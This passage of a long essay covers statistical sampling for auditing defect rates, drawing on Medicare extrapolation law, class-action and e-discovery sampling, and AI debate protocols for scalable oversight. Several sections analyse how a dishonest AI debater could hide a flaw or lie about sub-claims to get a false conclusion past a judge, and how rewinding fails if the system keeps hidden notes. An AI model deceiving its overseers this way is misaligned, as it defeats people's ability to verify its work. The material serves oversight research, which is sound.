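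It is also hard to predict which files will be bad. *The Distribution of Program Sizes and Its Implications* (2009) found that the largest 20% of programs in one version of Eclipse, a tool for programmers, had about 61% of the defects reported after release. But in *Are 20% of Files Responsible for 80% of Defects?* (2018), Walkinshaw and Minku studied 100 systems, where earlier studies had covered one to three, and found that a file's length was a poor guide to its defects. Programmers commonly repaired the most troublesome files together with others that rarely needed repair, so a judge who examined only the worst files would miss part of the problem.

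Clustering doesn't bias a lottery over the full list of functions. It becomes a problem when the judge draws whole files to save time, because functions in the same file tend to share an author, a purpose and mistakes. Survey statisticians measure the loss with the design effect:

1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of functions examined per file, and r measures how alike functions in the same file are. r is 0 if they are no more alike than functions from different files, and 1 if each file's functions are either all sound or all defective. Suppose the judge examines 20 functions in each of 12 files, and r is 0.2. The design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8, so the 240 functions give only as much information as 240 / 4.8 = 50 independent ones. With a defect rate of 2%, the margin of error would grow from about 1.8 percentage points to nearly 4.

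Examining a few functions per file can still be worthwhile. Suppose it takes 20 minutes to understand a file and another 10 minutes to examine each function in it. The 12 files would take 44 hours. Examining one function from each of 50 files would give about as much information in 25 hours, and examining three from each of 24 files would take 20. The best number per file depends on r, which the judge won't know in advance but could estimate from a small pilot sample.

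### Which claims a defect rate can express

A defect rate works best for claims about totals. If 50 steps each fail 2% of the time, the average number of failures is one, whether or not the failures are related. If each failure costs about the same to repair, the rate also predicts the average repair bill. The rate alone can't predict the chance of having no failures, which depends on how the failures are related.

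| Artifact | Claims that a per-item rate can express | Claims that need another test | A possible test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codebase | How many functions need repair | Whether the functions work together | Sample the calls between functions, and run the whole program |
| Novel | How many scenes are badly written or contradict an earlier one | Whether the plot resolves what it sets up | Sample the questions the story raises and look for the answers |
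| Plan | How many steps will fail on average | Whether the plan will succeed | Examine every essential step, its backups and its conflicts with other steps |

Even a perfect count of a novel's bad scenes leaves out much of what readers care about. Every scene could be well written and consistent with the others, and the book could still be dull because the same two characters have the same argument 12 times. The challenger could show the judge several of those scenes together, but the judge would have to consider the whole book to decide whether the repetition is a flaw or the point of the book.

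## How extrapolated error rates are contested in law

In American courts and government agencies, opposing parties regularly argue about an error rate that one of them estimated from a sample. This practice is most developed in Medicare, the public health insurance programme for people aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities. A clinic may send Medicare thousands of bills a year, and the government can't check every one against the patient's file. Its contractors review a sample of the bills, use it to estimate the total overpayment, and demand that amount back. The clinic can then dispute most of these steps before a series of reviewers and judges.

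### From a sample of bills to a repayment demand

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) runs the programme. CMS's *Guidance Regarding the Use of Statistical Sampling for Overpayment Estimation* (2019) sets out the procedure for its contractors. (CMS revised the chapter again in February 2024.) The main steps are as follows:

1. The contractor establishes that the clinic has a "sustained or high level of payment error", or that efforts to teach it the billing rules have failed.
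2. The contractor defines the universe, such as every bill that Medicare paid the clinic for laboratory tests over three months, and lists the units it could draw.
3. A statistician approves the method. The contractor draws a random sample and records the seed, so that anyone can repeat the draw.
4. Reviewers compare each sampled bill with the patient's medical records, under the rules in force on the day of treatment. They consult doctors where a decision requires medical judgement.
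5. The contractor records how much Medicare overpaid on each bill. An underpayment counts as a negative overpayment, and a bill with no records counts as an overpayment.
6. The contractor projects the total onto the whole list and usually demands the lower limit of a one-sided 90% confidence interval.

Suppose a clinic sent 5,000 bills of $200 each, and reviewers find that Medicare should have paid nothing on 30 of the 100 they sampled. The best estimate of the overpayment is 30% of $1 million, or $300,000. The contractor demands the lower limit, about $241,000. In roughly nine out of ten such audits, the clinic would owe at least as much as the contractor demanded.

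CMS sets no minimum sample size, and it does not accept a small sample as sufficient grounds for an objection. Using the lower limit makes this fairer, because a contractor that takes a smaller sample recovers less. If 400 bills had shown the same 30% error rate, the demand would have been about $272,000.

CMS uses the lower limit because it is taking money from someone who may not owe it, but a buyer of software needs the upper limit. After three defects in 100 functions, a judge who followed the Medicare practice would hold the proponent to a defect rate of about 1.1%, while the upper limit calculated earlier was 7.6%.

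### What a clinic can dispute

| What the clinic disputes | What it has to show | What happens if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| The list of bills | The list was wrong in a way that changed the sum | The contractor corrects the estimate or starts again |
| The random draw | The selection was not random, and this changed the sum | The same |
| The formula | The calculation was wrong | The same |
| A finding on one bill | The records support the payment | The contractor recalculates the projection |
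| The decision to project at all | Nothing it shows will help | Congress has barred review of a finding of high error |

CMS tells contractors that breaking one of its sampling instructions doesn't by itself invalidate a sample. A clinic contesting the result has to prove a statistical error that affected the amount demanded. This rule prevents a party from escaping a sound result because of a harmless paperwork error, but it puts a heavy burden on a clinic that can't afford a statistician.

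The list from which the sample is drawn can favour the agency even when the contractor follows the instructions, because CMS excludes units on which Medicare made no payment. Underpayments on partly paid bills can reduce the repayment demand, but a bill that Medicare wrongly refused to pay at all usually can't enter the sample.

Disputes about single bills can change the demand greatly. Suppose an appeal in the clinic example reverses ten of the 30 adverse findings. Those bills were worth $2,000, but the demand falls by about $92,000, to $149,000. In *Palm Valley Health Care Inc*, a contractor found overpayments of $81,681 on 29 home care bills and demanded about $12.6 million, or about $434,000 for each adverse finding.

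*Ashli Healthcare Inc. v. Kennedy* (2025), from the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, shows the usual course of an appeal. A contractor reviewed 90 bills, projected the result onto 5,545 and demanded $1,354,864. In a simple random sample of that size, each bill represents about 62. At the first level of appeal, a reviewer upheld the sampling method but reduced the demand because some of the rejected bills met Medicare's requirements.

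Objections can also lower a recommended repayment before an audit report is final. According to Mondaq's *How OIG Used Data Analytics And Extrapolation*, federal inspectors sampled 100 bills from a San Antonio hospital and reported in September 2026 that 27 broke the rules. After reading the hospital's objections, they dropped two bills and cut the recommended repayment from about $13.5 million to about $12.5 million.

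These appeals correct errors in only one direction. A clinic challenges the findings against it and has no reason to mention a bad bill that the reviewer accepted. One-sided appeals would also distort a debate. The error-prone judge in the earlier example reports a defect rate of 4.5% when the true rate is 2%. If only the proponent could appeal, and she overturned every false alarm, the reported rate would fall to 1.6%. The challenger therefore needs the same right to appeal a verdict of "sound".

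A clinic can successfully challenge an audit's sampling method and still face another audit. CMS lets the contractor correct the method if the appeal decision allows it, recover only the overpayments found in the sampled bills and begin a new review, or give up that money and take a new sample from the same period. In a debate, both samples would have to share one risk limit, as resubmitted versions of the code do.

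### The decision that nobody can review

Congress allowed extrapolation only after a finding of sustained or high error, or after education had failed. It barred administrative and judicial review of that finding in the same paragraph of the U.S. Code. CMS gives contractors several ways to reach the finding, including an error rate of at least 50% in a previous review, a history of breaking the rules, and allegations by current or former employees.

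The doctor in *Morgan v. Sebelius* (2012) tested this bar on review in the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of West Virginia. His appeals had reduced the demand from $614,222.95 to $61,922, and he argued that such a small sum couldn't reflect a high level of error. The court found the argument "intuitively appealing" but rejected it because Congress had barred review of the finding.

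Balko & Associates objected on statistical grounds to a contractor's demand for $857,109. According to JD Supra's *Third Circuit Holds Judicial Review of Extrapolated Overpayment Determinations is Precluded*, the contractor used one sample both to find a high error rate and to calculate the demand. An administrative judge rejected the projection because the contractor hadn't documented the finding of a high error rate well enough. Medicare's Appeals Council reversed that ruling, saying it had no power to review the finding, and the federal appeals court agreed that the law barred review. The final sum in *John Balko & Associates, Inc. v. Secretary* was $641,437.

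Using the same sample to decide whether to extrapolate and to estimate the overpayment can overstate what a clinic owes. Suppose 45% of a clinic's bills are wrong, all for the same amount, and a contractor extrapolates only when at least half of a sample of 100 are wrong. That happens about 18% of the time, always in samples that overstate the error rate. In about half of those cases, even the cautious lower limit is more than the clinic owes, compared with the usual one in ten. Basing the decision on a separate sample, or on an earlier review as in CMS's example, would avoid this. Likewise, a debate judge who uses a small pilot to decide whether a dispute deserves a full sample should leave the pilot out of the final estimate or use a test that accounts for its reuse.

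Broad challenges to the method still tend to fail. *11th Circ. Backs $2.5M Medicare Audit Repayment Demand* (Ferrarin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of a medical supplier's case. The supplier had not shown that the auditors' method violated the statute or its right to due process.

### The fight over Medicare Advantage audits

Under Medicare Advantage, the government pays private insurers a fixed monthly sum for each member. The sum depends partly on the illnesses the insurer reports, so CMS checks a sample of members' medical records for evidence of them. In 2010, CMS announced that it would project the results onto everyone covered by a contract. As of October 2025, it had not done this in any audit, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *Decision Vacating CMS Rule Governing RADV Audits Has Important Implications* (2025).

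Insurers mainly object that CMS audits their diagnosis codes against medical records but sets the price of each code using traditional Medicare bills, whose diagnoses it doesn't check against records. Suppose traditional Medicare has 100 patients with a diabetes code, but only 90 have diabetes, and each of those costs an extra $1,000. The extra cost is $90,000 across 100 codes, so CMS sets the price of a code at $900. An insurer with the same patients and the same mistakes also receives $90,000, which exactly covers its extra costs. If an audit then takes back the money for the ten unsupported codes, the insurer is left with $81,000 to cover the same $90,000 in costs.

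CMS accepted this point in 2012 and planned an offset called the fee-for-service adjuster. In 2018 it proposed dropping the adjuster, citing a study in which such errors did not lead to systematic payment error. It also thought that correcting payments only for the insurers it audited would be unfair. The 2023 final rule allowed projection without the adjuster, but for new reasons, chiefly that the legal requirement of equivalent payment didn't apply to these audits.

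In *Humana Inc. v. Becerra* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas vacated the rule because CMS had not given the public fair notice of those reasons. The court did not decide whether projection without an adjuster is accurate or lawful. The government appealed. *5th Circ. Hints CMS Medicare Advantage Rule May Violate APA* (Brewer, 2026) reported that the judges seemed doubtful of the government's case at a hearing on 5 October 2026.

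CMS released a new proposal on 16 November 2026 to project audit results from payment year 2018 onwards, still without the adjuster, and is taking comments until 19 January 2027. According to Legal 500's *RADV Returns To Center Stage In CMS's CRUSH Proposed Rule* (2026), CMS also wants to sample from smaller groups of members, which would let it use smaller samples. It already audits selected groups. According to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Releases PY 2020 RADV Audit Methods And Instructions* (2026), CMS draws 35 to 200 members per contract for payment year 2020 from those its models rate as most likely to have caused overpayments. An error rate from that group can't fairly represent the insurer's other members.

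The adjuster problem could easily arise in a debate. Suppose a buyer learns that in codebases that work well, about 5% of functions fail ordinary tests, and adopts 5% as the tolerable rate. In the debate, a challenger searches each sampled function for any permitted input that breaks it. If this search finds twice as many defects as ordinary tests do, a typical good codebase will show a rate of 10% and fail. The buyer therefore has to set the tolerable rate using the same kind of check that the judge will apply.

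### When a sample can stand for individual people

Medicare seeks one sum from one clinic, so it doesn't need to know which of the unexamined bills were wrong. But in a lawsuit on behalf of many people, each person usually has a separate right to compensation, and the defendant may have a separate defence against each.

In *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), about 1.5 million women said that Wal-Mart had discriminated against them in pay and promotion. Local managers made most of those decisions. The women offered statements from about 120 employees, roughly one for every 12,500 women, covering about 235 of 3,400 stores. The US Supreme Court found this far too little to show a general policy of discrimination. It also thought that a few stores could account for differences in average pay across a region.

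In Wal-Mart v. Dukes, a lower court had suggested trying a sample of the women's discrimination claims, applying the success rate to the remaining claims and multiplying by the average award. The Supreme Court rejected this "Trial by Formula" because Wal-Mart was entitled to defend its treatment of each woman. Random selection would not have solved that problem, because even a perfect estimate that 30% of the women had valid claims wouldn't show which women they were.

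In *Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016), the US Supreme Court accepted a sample as evidence. More than 3,000 workers at an Iowa pork plant wanted pay for the time they spent putting on and taking off protective gear, but Tyson had not recorded that time. Their expert analysed 744 video observations and estimated an average of 18 minutes a day in two departments and 21.25 in a third. A second expert added those minutes to each worker's timesheets to see who had worked unpaid overtime.

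The Court's test was whether each worker could have used the same study in an individual lawsuit. Tyson's pork workers could, because they did similar work in one plant under one pay policy, and an older precedent let workers rely on reasonable inferences when their employer had failed to keep records. A woman at Wal-Mart, by contrast, could not have won her own case by showing how other managers had treated other women. Tyson also chose not to present a rival expert.

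The jury awarded about $2.9 million, less than half of what the workers' expert had calculated. The verdict did not show how many minutes the jury had accepted, so it was hard to tell which workers were owed overtime. Chief Justice Roberts discussed this problem in a separate opinion, and the Court left the trial judge to decide how to distribute the money.

The codebase dispute resembles the Medicare cases as long as the verdict concerns the whole codebase. It would resemble *Dukes* if ten contractors had each written 1,000 functions and the buyer withheld 6% of each contractor's fee after finding an overall defect rate of 6%. A contractor whose functions all worked could rightly object. To treat the contractors differently, the judge would need to sample each one's work separately, which could take about ten times as many draws for the same precision.

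### Sampling what one party threw away

Before an American civil trial, each side must hand over the relevant documents that the other requests. A company with a million emails usually searches them with software, and its own lawyers decide which results are relevant. The other side can't read the emails they discarded. Lawyers therefore use the elusion test, in which someone reads a random sample of the discarded emails to estimate how many relevant ones the search missed.

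Suppose a company hands over 50,000 relevant emails and discards 950,000. Reviewers read 2,400 of the discarded emails and find that 24, or 1%, are relevant. At that rate, the search would have missed 9,500 relevant emails and found 50,000 of 59,500, or about 84%. Lawyers call this share recall. Allowing for sampling error, recall is probably between 78% and 89%.

A search can also have a low elusion rate and still miss most of the relevant emails. If the company had handed over only 5,000 emails and discarded 995,000, the same 1% rate would mean that it had missed 9,950 relevant ones, and recall would be only about 33%. A party that reports "99% of what we discarded was irrelevant" may be telling the truth in both cases, so the judge needs to know how many emails the party handed over and how many it discarded.

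Courts have ordered sampling tests when the parties disagreed about them. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt* (2018), a federal magistrate judge in Illinois required a random sample of the documents that a keyword search had left out, with 95% confidence and a margin of error of two percentage points. A sample that meets those requirements contains about 2,400 documents.

The company's own reviewers often read the sampled documents, and they may repeat the mistakes that put a document in the discard pile. To guard against this, a 2018 order in the price-fixing case *In re Broiler Chicken Antitrust Litigation* required a mixed sample of 500 documents that reviewers had marked relevant, 500 that they had marked irrelevant and 2,000 that the software had excluded. An expert judged all 3,000 without knowing which group each came from. The other side received the relevant documents found, apart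 from privileged ones, so it could see whether the misses were important.

The earlier check on functions that the proponent had marked as sound works the same way. Hiding the marks from the judge would be harder than in a document review, because a party's arguments about a function usually reveal how that party marked it. The judge could give a provisional verdict before hearing the arguments.

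### Rules that a debate could copy

Several of these practices need little more than written rules and a computer. A debate's rules could require the judge to recalculate the rate whenever someone overturns a verdict, and to hide a function's mark from whoever examines it first. They could also include CMS's rule that an objection must affect the result. Three functions missing from a list of 10,000 could change the defect rate by at most about 0.03 percentage points, so if the challenger showed that they were missing, the judge could add them and continue.

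It is harder to find an equivalent for medical records in AI debate. A nurse or doctor normally writes them at the time of treatment, for reasons other than an audit, and a laboratory or pharmacy may hold matching records. Witnesses in court also speak under oath. A debater, by contrast, explains a function after it has been drawn for the sample, and does so to win. The code's change history and earlier test logs are closer to medical records, but they are weaker evidence if the same AI system also produced them.

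Medicare appeals go through up to four levels of review before they reach a federal court, with new reviewers at each level. A debate normally has one judge, and a second judge of the same kind could miss the same errors. A useful appeal therefore needs a reviewer who is more capable or has more time, such as a panel of experts. The panel could hear a limited number of appeals from each side without re-examining the whole sample.

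Penalties are probably the hardest part to copy. Someone who knowingly submits a false bill to Medicare can owe three times the government's loss plus a fine for each bill. American lawyers must sign their responses to document requests, and a court can punish them for signing without a reasonable inquiry. These penalties matter because most lies never enter a sample. If a judge draws 240 of 10,000 functions at random, a lie about one particular function has a 2.4% chance of being in the sample. Even if the judge recognised every sampled lie, the penalty would have to be about 41 times what the debater gained from the lie to make lying unprofitable.

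If a debate imposed a penalty as heavy as making a party forfeit after one false statement, an honest proponent who misjudged one function could lose too. Courts keep many of their harshest penalties for people who knew their statements were false, but a weak judge would find it very hard to establish what an AI debater knew.

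## What debate theory proves about sampling sub-claims

Debate theorists break a conclusion into sub-claims, such as "function 3,121 is sound", and work out how many of them a judge has to check to catch a false conclusion. Their proofs rely on the fact that a random sample will probably miss a single lie but is much more likely to include one of many. A proponent who wants to pass off a defect rate of 6% as 2%, for example, has to lie about some 400 functions.

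### One objection in a long chain of judgements

The joint random number described earlier is one step in a protocol called doubly-efficient debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed it for tasks that a person could check in full, given enough time. The debaters work through an agreed plan, and many of its steps call for human judgement. Because people disagree, each judgement is a probability, namely the chance that a person would answer yes. The debate runs as follows:

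1. At each step, the proponent states the probability of a yes.
2. The random number turns that probability into an actual yes or no, and the plan continues from that answer.
3. The challenger can object once, at any step, and his objection ends the debate.
4. If he objects, the judge puts that one question to people many times. The proponent wins if the share of yes answers is close enough to the probability she stated.
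5. If he never objects, the answer at the last step decides the debate.

In one example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and the plan leaves out studies with clear methodological flaws. The proponent states a probability of 3/4 that a person would find such a flaw in one study, and the challenger objects. If about three quarters of the raters find the flaw, the proponent wins the whole debate, and nobody has to review the other studies.

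A single objection is enough only if small errors can't add up. Over 10,000 steps, the proponent might misstate every probability by an amount too small to detect and still change the final answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the plan to meet a Lipschitz condition, which limits how far the result can move:

change in the chance of a final yes < K × largest change in the probability of any one judgement

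Suppose K is 1. If every probability the proponent states is within one percentage point of the truth, the chance of a final yes is within one point of its correct value. To move it further, she has to misstate at least one probability by more than a point, and the challenger can object to that probability.

The table shows what the constants printed in the November 2023 version imply when K is 1, for a plan that reaches the right answer at least two thirds of the time.

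| Quantity | Formula | Value for K = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision parameter, d | 150K | 150 |
| Gap at which the judge rejects a stated probability | 1/(4d) | 1/600, or 0.17 percentage points |
| Answers the judge collects on the disputed question | 192d² ln 100 | 19.9 million |
| Honest proponent's chance of winning with a true claim | | At least 60% |
| Proponent's chance of winning with a false claim, against an honest challenger | | At most 40% |

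To reduce the risk of a wrong verdict to 5%, the judge would have to repeat the debate about 65 times and go with the majority verdict. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also verified the theorem in Lean, a program that checks proofs. They used different constants in the Lean version, and they advise readers to trust those if unsure.

No judge could collect 19.9 million answers to one question, but the proof doesn't require that many. It requires an estimate within 1/1,200 of the true probability at least 98% of the time, and Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, guarantees this with 3.3 million answers. The plan's unreliability adds more to the number. If the plan reached the right answer at least 98% of the time instead of two thirds, the same proof would work with d = 3 and about 8,000 answers.

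The protocol is poorly suited to counting defects. A plan that draws one function at random and reports the verdict on it has a K of about 1, but one function can't distinguish a defect rate of 2% from one of 6%. The earlier test, with 259 draws and a limit of nine defects, has a K of about 35, because its chance of passing falls by up to about 35 percentage points for each extra percentage point in the defect rate. The number of human answers required grows with K², so with the printed constants this test would need about 24 billion answers, whereas the judge could examine the 259 functions directly. The protocol is more useful for a long plan in which each step depends on the earlier ones, because the number of human answers depends on K and not on the number of steps.

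### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

Doubly-efficient debate requires the proponent to write out the whole argument in a form that people could check. For a large codebase, that could mean documenting how and why every part works. In a recursive debate, such as the halving game, she details only the sub-claim in dispute. This saves a lot of work, but it also lets her hide a flaw where neither debater can find it.

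In what theorists call the obfuscated arguments problem, both debaters know that an argument is wrong somewhere, but neither knows where. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with a number that is the product of two very large primes. A quick test shows that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. A dishonest proponent claims that it is prime, splits the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that no range contains a factor. Both debaters know that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one. If only one is false, a challenger who guesses has a one in ten chance of picking it. The proponent then splits the range he picked into ten again, and after six rounds his chance of having picked the false claim every time is one in a million.

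In prover-estimator debate, the challenger only has to state how likely each sub-claim is to be true; he doesn't have to find the flaw. The proponent then has to pick a sub-claim on which his estimate is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low. Her reward depends on how far off the estimate is.

If one of ten sub-claims is false and neither debater knows which, the challenger can give each a 10% chance of being false. The proponent will probably pick a true one, where the challenger's estimate is off by only ten percentage points. If she hides the flaw among ten more sub-claims in the next round, his estimate will be off by about one point, so she gains very little. But an honest proponent who knows all the answers can find the challenger's real mistakes. The rewards also grow each round, so catching a mistake late outweighs anything she lost earlier.

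The challenger could abuse this by spreading small doubts over a sound argument. As with the plan of 50 steps, a small doubt about each sub-claim can make a conclusion that needs all of them look unlikely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore guarantee a win for an honest proponent only if her argument is ρ-stable. Suppose each of her answers has at most a probability ε of being changed. The argument is ρ-stable if the conclusion then changes with probability at most

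ρ × ε

This has to hold no matter how the changes are related. An earlier version of the paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, which caused an error in the main theorem. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, three of the paper's authors, found and fixed the error. The July 2026 version instead limits the change in each sub-claim's overall probability.

A claim can be much more likely to fall when errors are related. Suppose 66 of 99 papers support a claim, and the claim stands if a majority do. It falls if at least 17 of the 66 are wrong. If each paper has a 5% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the chance of this is about one in 55 million. If errors instead always come in groups of exactly 17, chosen at random from the 66, each paper can still have a 5% chance of being wrong, but the claim falls about 19% of the time. The corrected definition covers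 this case, with a ρ of about 4.

A true argument that isn't stable can lose, so the stability condition limits what the method can prove. The challenger can still beat a false argument on average without it, so safety doesn't depend on the condition. But he may need a lot of computing. In the proof, his work contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q sub-claims at a time, which is about a billion for ten sub-claims and about 10^89 for the 99 papers.

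### How many sub-claims would have to be false

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, by Chen, Li and Xun with Brown-Cohen, describes a simpler protocol. The proponent lists the sub-claims, states which are true, and combines them into a conclusion using a rule that everyone has accepted. The challenger wins at once if he shows that this conclusion is too sensitive to small numbers of errors. Otherwise, he draws one sub-claim at random and the debate continues on that one.

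Li and colleagues measure sensitivity with fractional block sensitivity. A sensitive block is a set of sub-claims that would overturn the conclusion if the proponent's answers to all of them were wrong. Give each sensitive block B a weight w(B) of zero or more, so that for any sub-claim i, the blocks containing it have a total weight of at most 1. The fractional block sensitivity, or fbs, is the largest total that all the weights can reach:

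fbs = max Σ w(B), with Σ w(B) ≤ 1 over the blocks that contain i, for every i

If an error in any one of 99 sub-claims is enough to overturn the conclusion, each sub-claim is a block with a weight of 1, and the fractional block sensitivity (fbs) is 99. If it takes many errors to overturn the conclusion, the blocks are large and overlap, so their weights have to be smaller.

A second calculation, the dual, always gives the same number and tells the challenger how to draw. It puts a weight t(i) of zero or more on each sub-claim, so that every sensitive block has a total weight of at least 1, and makes the overall total as small as possible:

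fbs = min Σ t(i), with Σ t(i) ≥ 1 over the sub-claims in B, for every sensitive block B

The challenger draws sub-claim i, which has weight t(i), with probability t(i)/fbs. If the conclusion is false, the sub-claims that the proponent answered wrongly form a sensitive block, because correcting them all would reverse her conclusion. Their weights add up to at least 1, so he draws one of them with probability at least 1/fbs. He needs to understand how the argument fits together, but he doesn't need to know which sub-claims are false.

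In the main example, a claim is true if most of the papers in a field support it, and the proponent states that two thirds do. If the claim is false, no more than half of them do, so she is wrong about at least a sixth of all the papers. The challenger draws a paper at random from the two thirds she listed as supporting the claim, so the chance of drawing one that doesn't support it is at least (1/6)/(2/3), or one in four.

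Many claims about defect rates are thresholds of this kind. If the proponent marks m items as sound and her conclusion needs at least c, it takes m − c + 1 false marks to overturn it. The weights in the dual are then equal, and

fbs = m / (m − c + 1)

The last column of the table gives the number of different items the judge must check to have a 95% chance of finding a false mark if the conclusion is false.

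| Conclusion | Items marked as true or sound | False marks needed to overturn it | fbs | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most of 99 papers support the claim | 66 | 17 | 3.9 | 10 |
| Most of 99 papers support the claim | 50 | 1 | 50 | 48 |
| All 99 sub-claims are true (logical AND) | 99 | 1 | 99 | 95 |
| At least 9,400 of 10,000 functions are sound | 9,900 | 501 | 19.8 | 58 |

The last row is almost the same as the auditor's earlier test, in which 59 sound functions ruled out a defect rate of 5%. The proponent's conclusion can be false only if at least about 5% of her marks are false, so checking her marks takes about as much work as testing for a 5% defect rate. For large lists, the number of checks is roughly three times the fbs, by the rule of three.

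The parties have to set a limit on the fbs in advance, and a proponent who exceeds it loses at once. Li and colleagues argue that people should distrust a conclusion that relies on fuzzy judgements and would fail if any one of them were wrong. This seems reasonable for a survey of research papers, but a proponent will sometimes lose even though her claim is true. A proponent with 50 supporting papers out of 99 loses under any limit below 50, whereas election officials respond to a very narrow margin by counting every ballot. In the codebase dispute, an honest proponent who marks 9,800 functions as sound to support "at least 9,400" has an fbs of 24.4, so she would also lose under a limit of 20.

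The dual also shows how to treat critical items. Suppose the conclusion requires all 150 functions that handle logins, payments and data deletion to be sound, as well as at least 9,400 functions overall. The proponent marks 9,900 as sound, including the 150. Each critical function has a weight of 1, because a defect in it alone would overturn the conclusion, and each of the other 9,750 has a weight of 1/501. The fbs is 150 + 9,750/501, or about 169, and almost nine tenths of the draws should go to the critical functions. It would be quicker to examine all 150 once and sample the rest, as auditors do.

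### Sub-claims within sub-claims

A sub-claim may itself be too hard for the judge. The proponent then has to break the sub-claim that the challenger drew into smaller ones, and so on down to a question that the judge can answer directly. If the conclusion is false and the fbs is at most ρ at each of d levels, the challenger has at least a 1/ρ chance at each level of moving from one false claim to another. His chance of ending on a false statement is therefore at least

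1/ρ^d

The table shows how many independent debates it takes to catch a false conclusion 95% of the time if the challenger has only this minimum chance in each one.

| Levels | Bottom-level questions, with 99 sub-claims at each step | Debates needed if ρ = 4 | Debates needed if ρ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 11 | 59 |
| 2 | 9,801 | 47 | 1,197 |
| 3 | 970,299 | 191 | 23,965 |

This is far less work than answering every question, but with a ρ of 20, each extra level of depth multiplies the number of debates by about 20. A debate about a defect rate should therefore stay shallow, and it usually can, because the judge can often rule on a sampled function directly.

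Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better under the same conditions. Suppose someone makes the conclusion false by choosing a sensitive block at random, in proportion to the weights w(B), and making every answer in it wrong. Each sub-claim has at most a 1/fbs chance of being in that block, so a judge who checks m of them has at most an m/fbs chance of finding a wrong answer. With d levels, the limit is m/ρ^d. A judge who wants to be right 95% of the time, whether the conclusion is true or false, must therefore check at least 0.9ρ^d answers. For three levels and a ρ of 4 that is 58, compared with 191 debates in the table, so a better protocol might save about two thirds of the work but not much more.

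In the proof, the judge has an honest challenger and can see every sub-claim, but the limit still holds. The proof assumes that all the bottom-level questions are different and that human judgement is a black box. The judge can get an answer to any question but learns nothing about how people arrive at it, so an answer about one function reveals nothing about another. Mathematicians have found much more powerful methods for computations whose inner workings they can inspect. Li and colleagues doubt that these would work for human judgement, because using them would almost require reading the code behind it.

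Some sub-claims about software don't depend on human judgement. If the proponent can give a formal proof that a function meets its specification, a computer can check the proof. In the prover-estimator paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues similarly suggest using machine-checked proofs for the mathematical parts of an argument and debate for the rest. Machine-checked proofs would help most with conclusions that need every sub-claim to be true, because sampling works worst for those.

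### Checking one AI system without an opponent

Debate relies on two AI systems of similar ability, at least one of which argues for the truth. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider this assumption worrying, and *How to Avoid Debate* shows how to do without it for some tasks. These tasks must be ε-robust, meaning the result stays the same even if up to a share ε of the human answers change.

In the simplest version, a single AI system lists every question people would have to answer for the task, gives an answer to each, and publishes a hash that commits it to the list. It then gives a short cryptographic proof that the result follows from those answers. The judge picks a random sample of entries, with a size proportional to 1/ε, and checks them with people. If the result is false, more than a fraction ε of the answers must be wrong, so the judge will probably find a wrong one.

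Suppose that 800 of the 10,000 functions are defective and the buyer accepts at most 500. An AI system that wants the codebase to pass has to give at least 300 false answers, or 3% of the total, and 99 random checks will find at least one of them 95% of the time. The cryptographic proof only protects against an opponent with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues also give a version that protects against an opponent with unlimited computing power, but it needs more checks when later questions depend on earlier answers.

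They suggest that people could make many tasks robust through repetition, for example by asking several people the same question and taking the majority answer. That reduces random mistakes, but it doesn't help when a conclusion needs every function to be sound. If 10,000 functions each get k answers, someone can reverse the conclusion by changing about half of the k answers for one function, which is about one in 20,000 of all the answers, however large k is.

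*Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the cryptography with rewinding, which is possible with an AI system but not with a human witness. The judge can save a copy of the system's state after it has settled its answers, ask about one of them, then restore the saved state and ask about another. The system has no memory of the first question when it gets the second, so it can't adjust its answers to fit the questions. This fails if the system can store notes somewhere that the judge doesn't reset.

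Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on handwritten digits, in a variation on the early debate experiment. A classifier guesses the digit from each of many sets of six pixels taken from one image, and the question is whether most of its guesses match a given digit. As they increased the number of sets from 2^8 (256) to 2^26 (about 67 million), the judge's median number of checks stayed between 74 and 80, typically 76. The judge's chance of accepting a false result was less than one in a trillion.

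So few checks were enough because the majorities were large. Changing the result would typically have required changing more than 30% of the guesses, and for the smallest task the researchers had chosen images with clear majorities. With the 3% margin from the codebase example, the same level of certainty would take about 930 checks. The judge's computer also had other work to do, so judging was faster than running the whole task only above about seven million sets. The system under test took about 60 times as long as running the task directly. The experiment looked up the answers in a table, so both comparisons would be more favorable if each answer came from a slow AI model or a person.

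A judge could settle a plain majority like this one without help from the AI system. If at least 81% of the guesses match the digit, a random sample of about 115 would show the right majority with the same certainty. The protocol saves only about a third of the checks. It helps more when later questions depend on earlier answers, or when the judge can't easily combine the answers.

### Margins in audits and in proofs

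An auditor's margin is the distance between the defect rate a party claims and the rate that would overturn the verdict. Robustness and fbs measure much the same thing. In the codebase examples, the number of checks is about three divided by the share of answers that would have to be false.

Committed marks, such as the machine records in a comparison audit, help a lot when the margin is narrow. Halving the margin can roughly quadruple the draws needed to estimate a rate from a sample, but if a single false mark decides the case, it only doubles the number of marks to check.

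The margin in Li and colleagues' protocol comes from the proponent's claims, while robustness depends on the true answers, which nobody knows in advance. Suppose the conclusion is "at least 9,400 functions are sound" and only 9,399 are. A single AI system can reverse the result with one false answer, and a sample of 58 will almost certainly miss it. The proofs for robust tasks give no protection in this case because the true count is too close to the threshold. If the protocol caps fractional block sensitivity (fbs) at 20, the proponent has to mark at least 9,894 functions as sound. At least 495 of those marks are then false, and the challenger has a 5% chance of hitting one with each draw. An ordinary audit sample also protects against this case, since its upper limit on the defect rate is valid whatever the true rate is.

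### An accurate judge and an agreed rule

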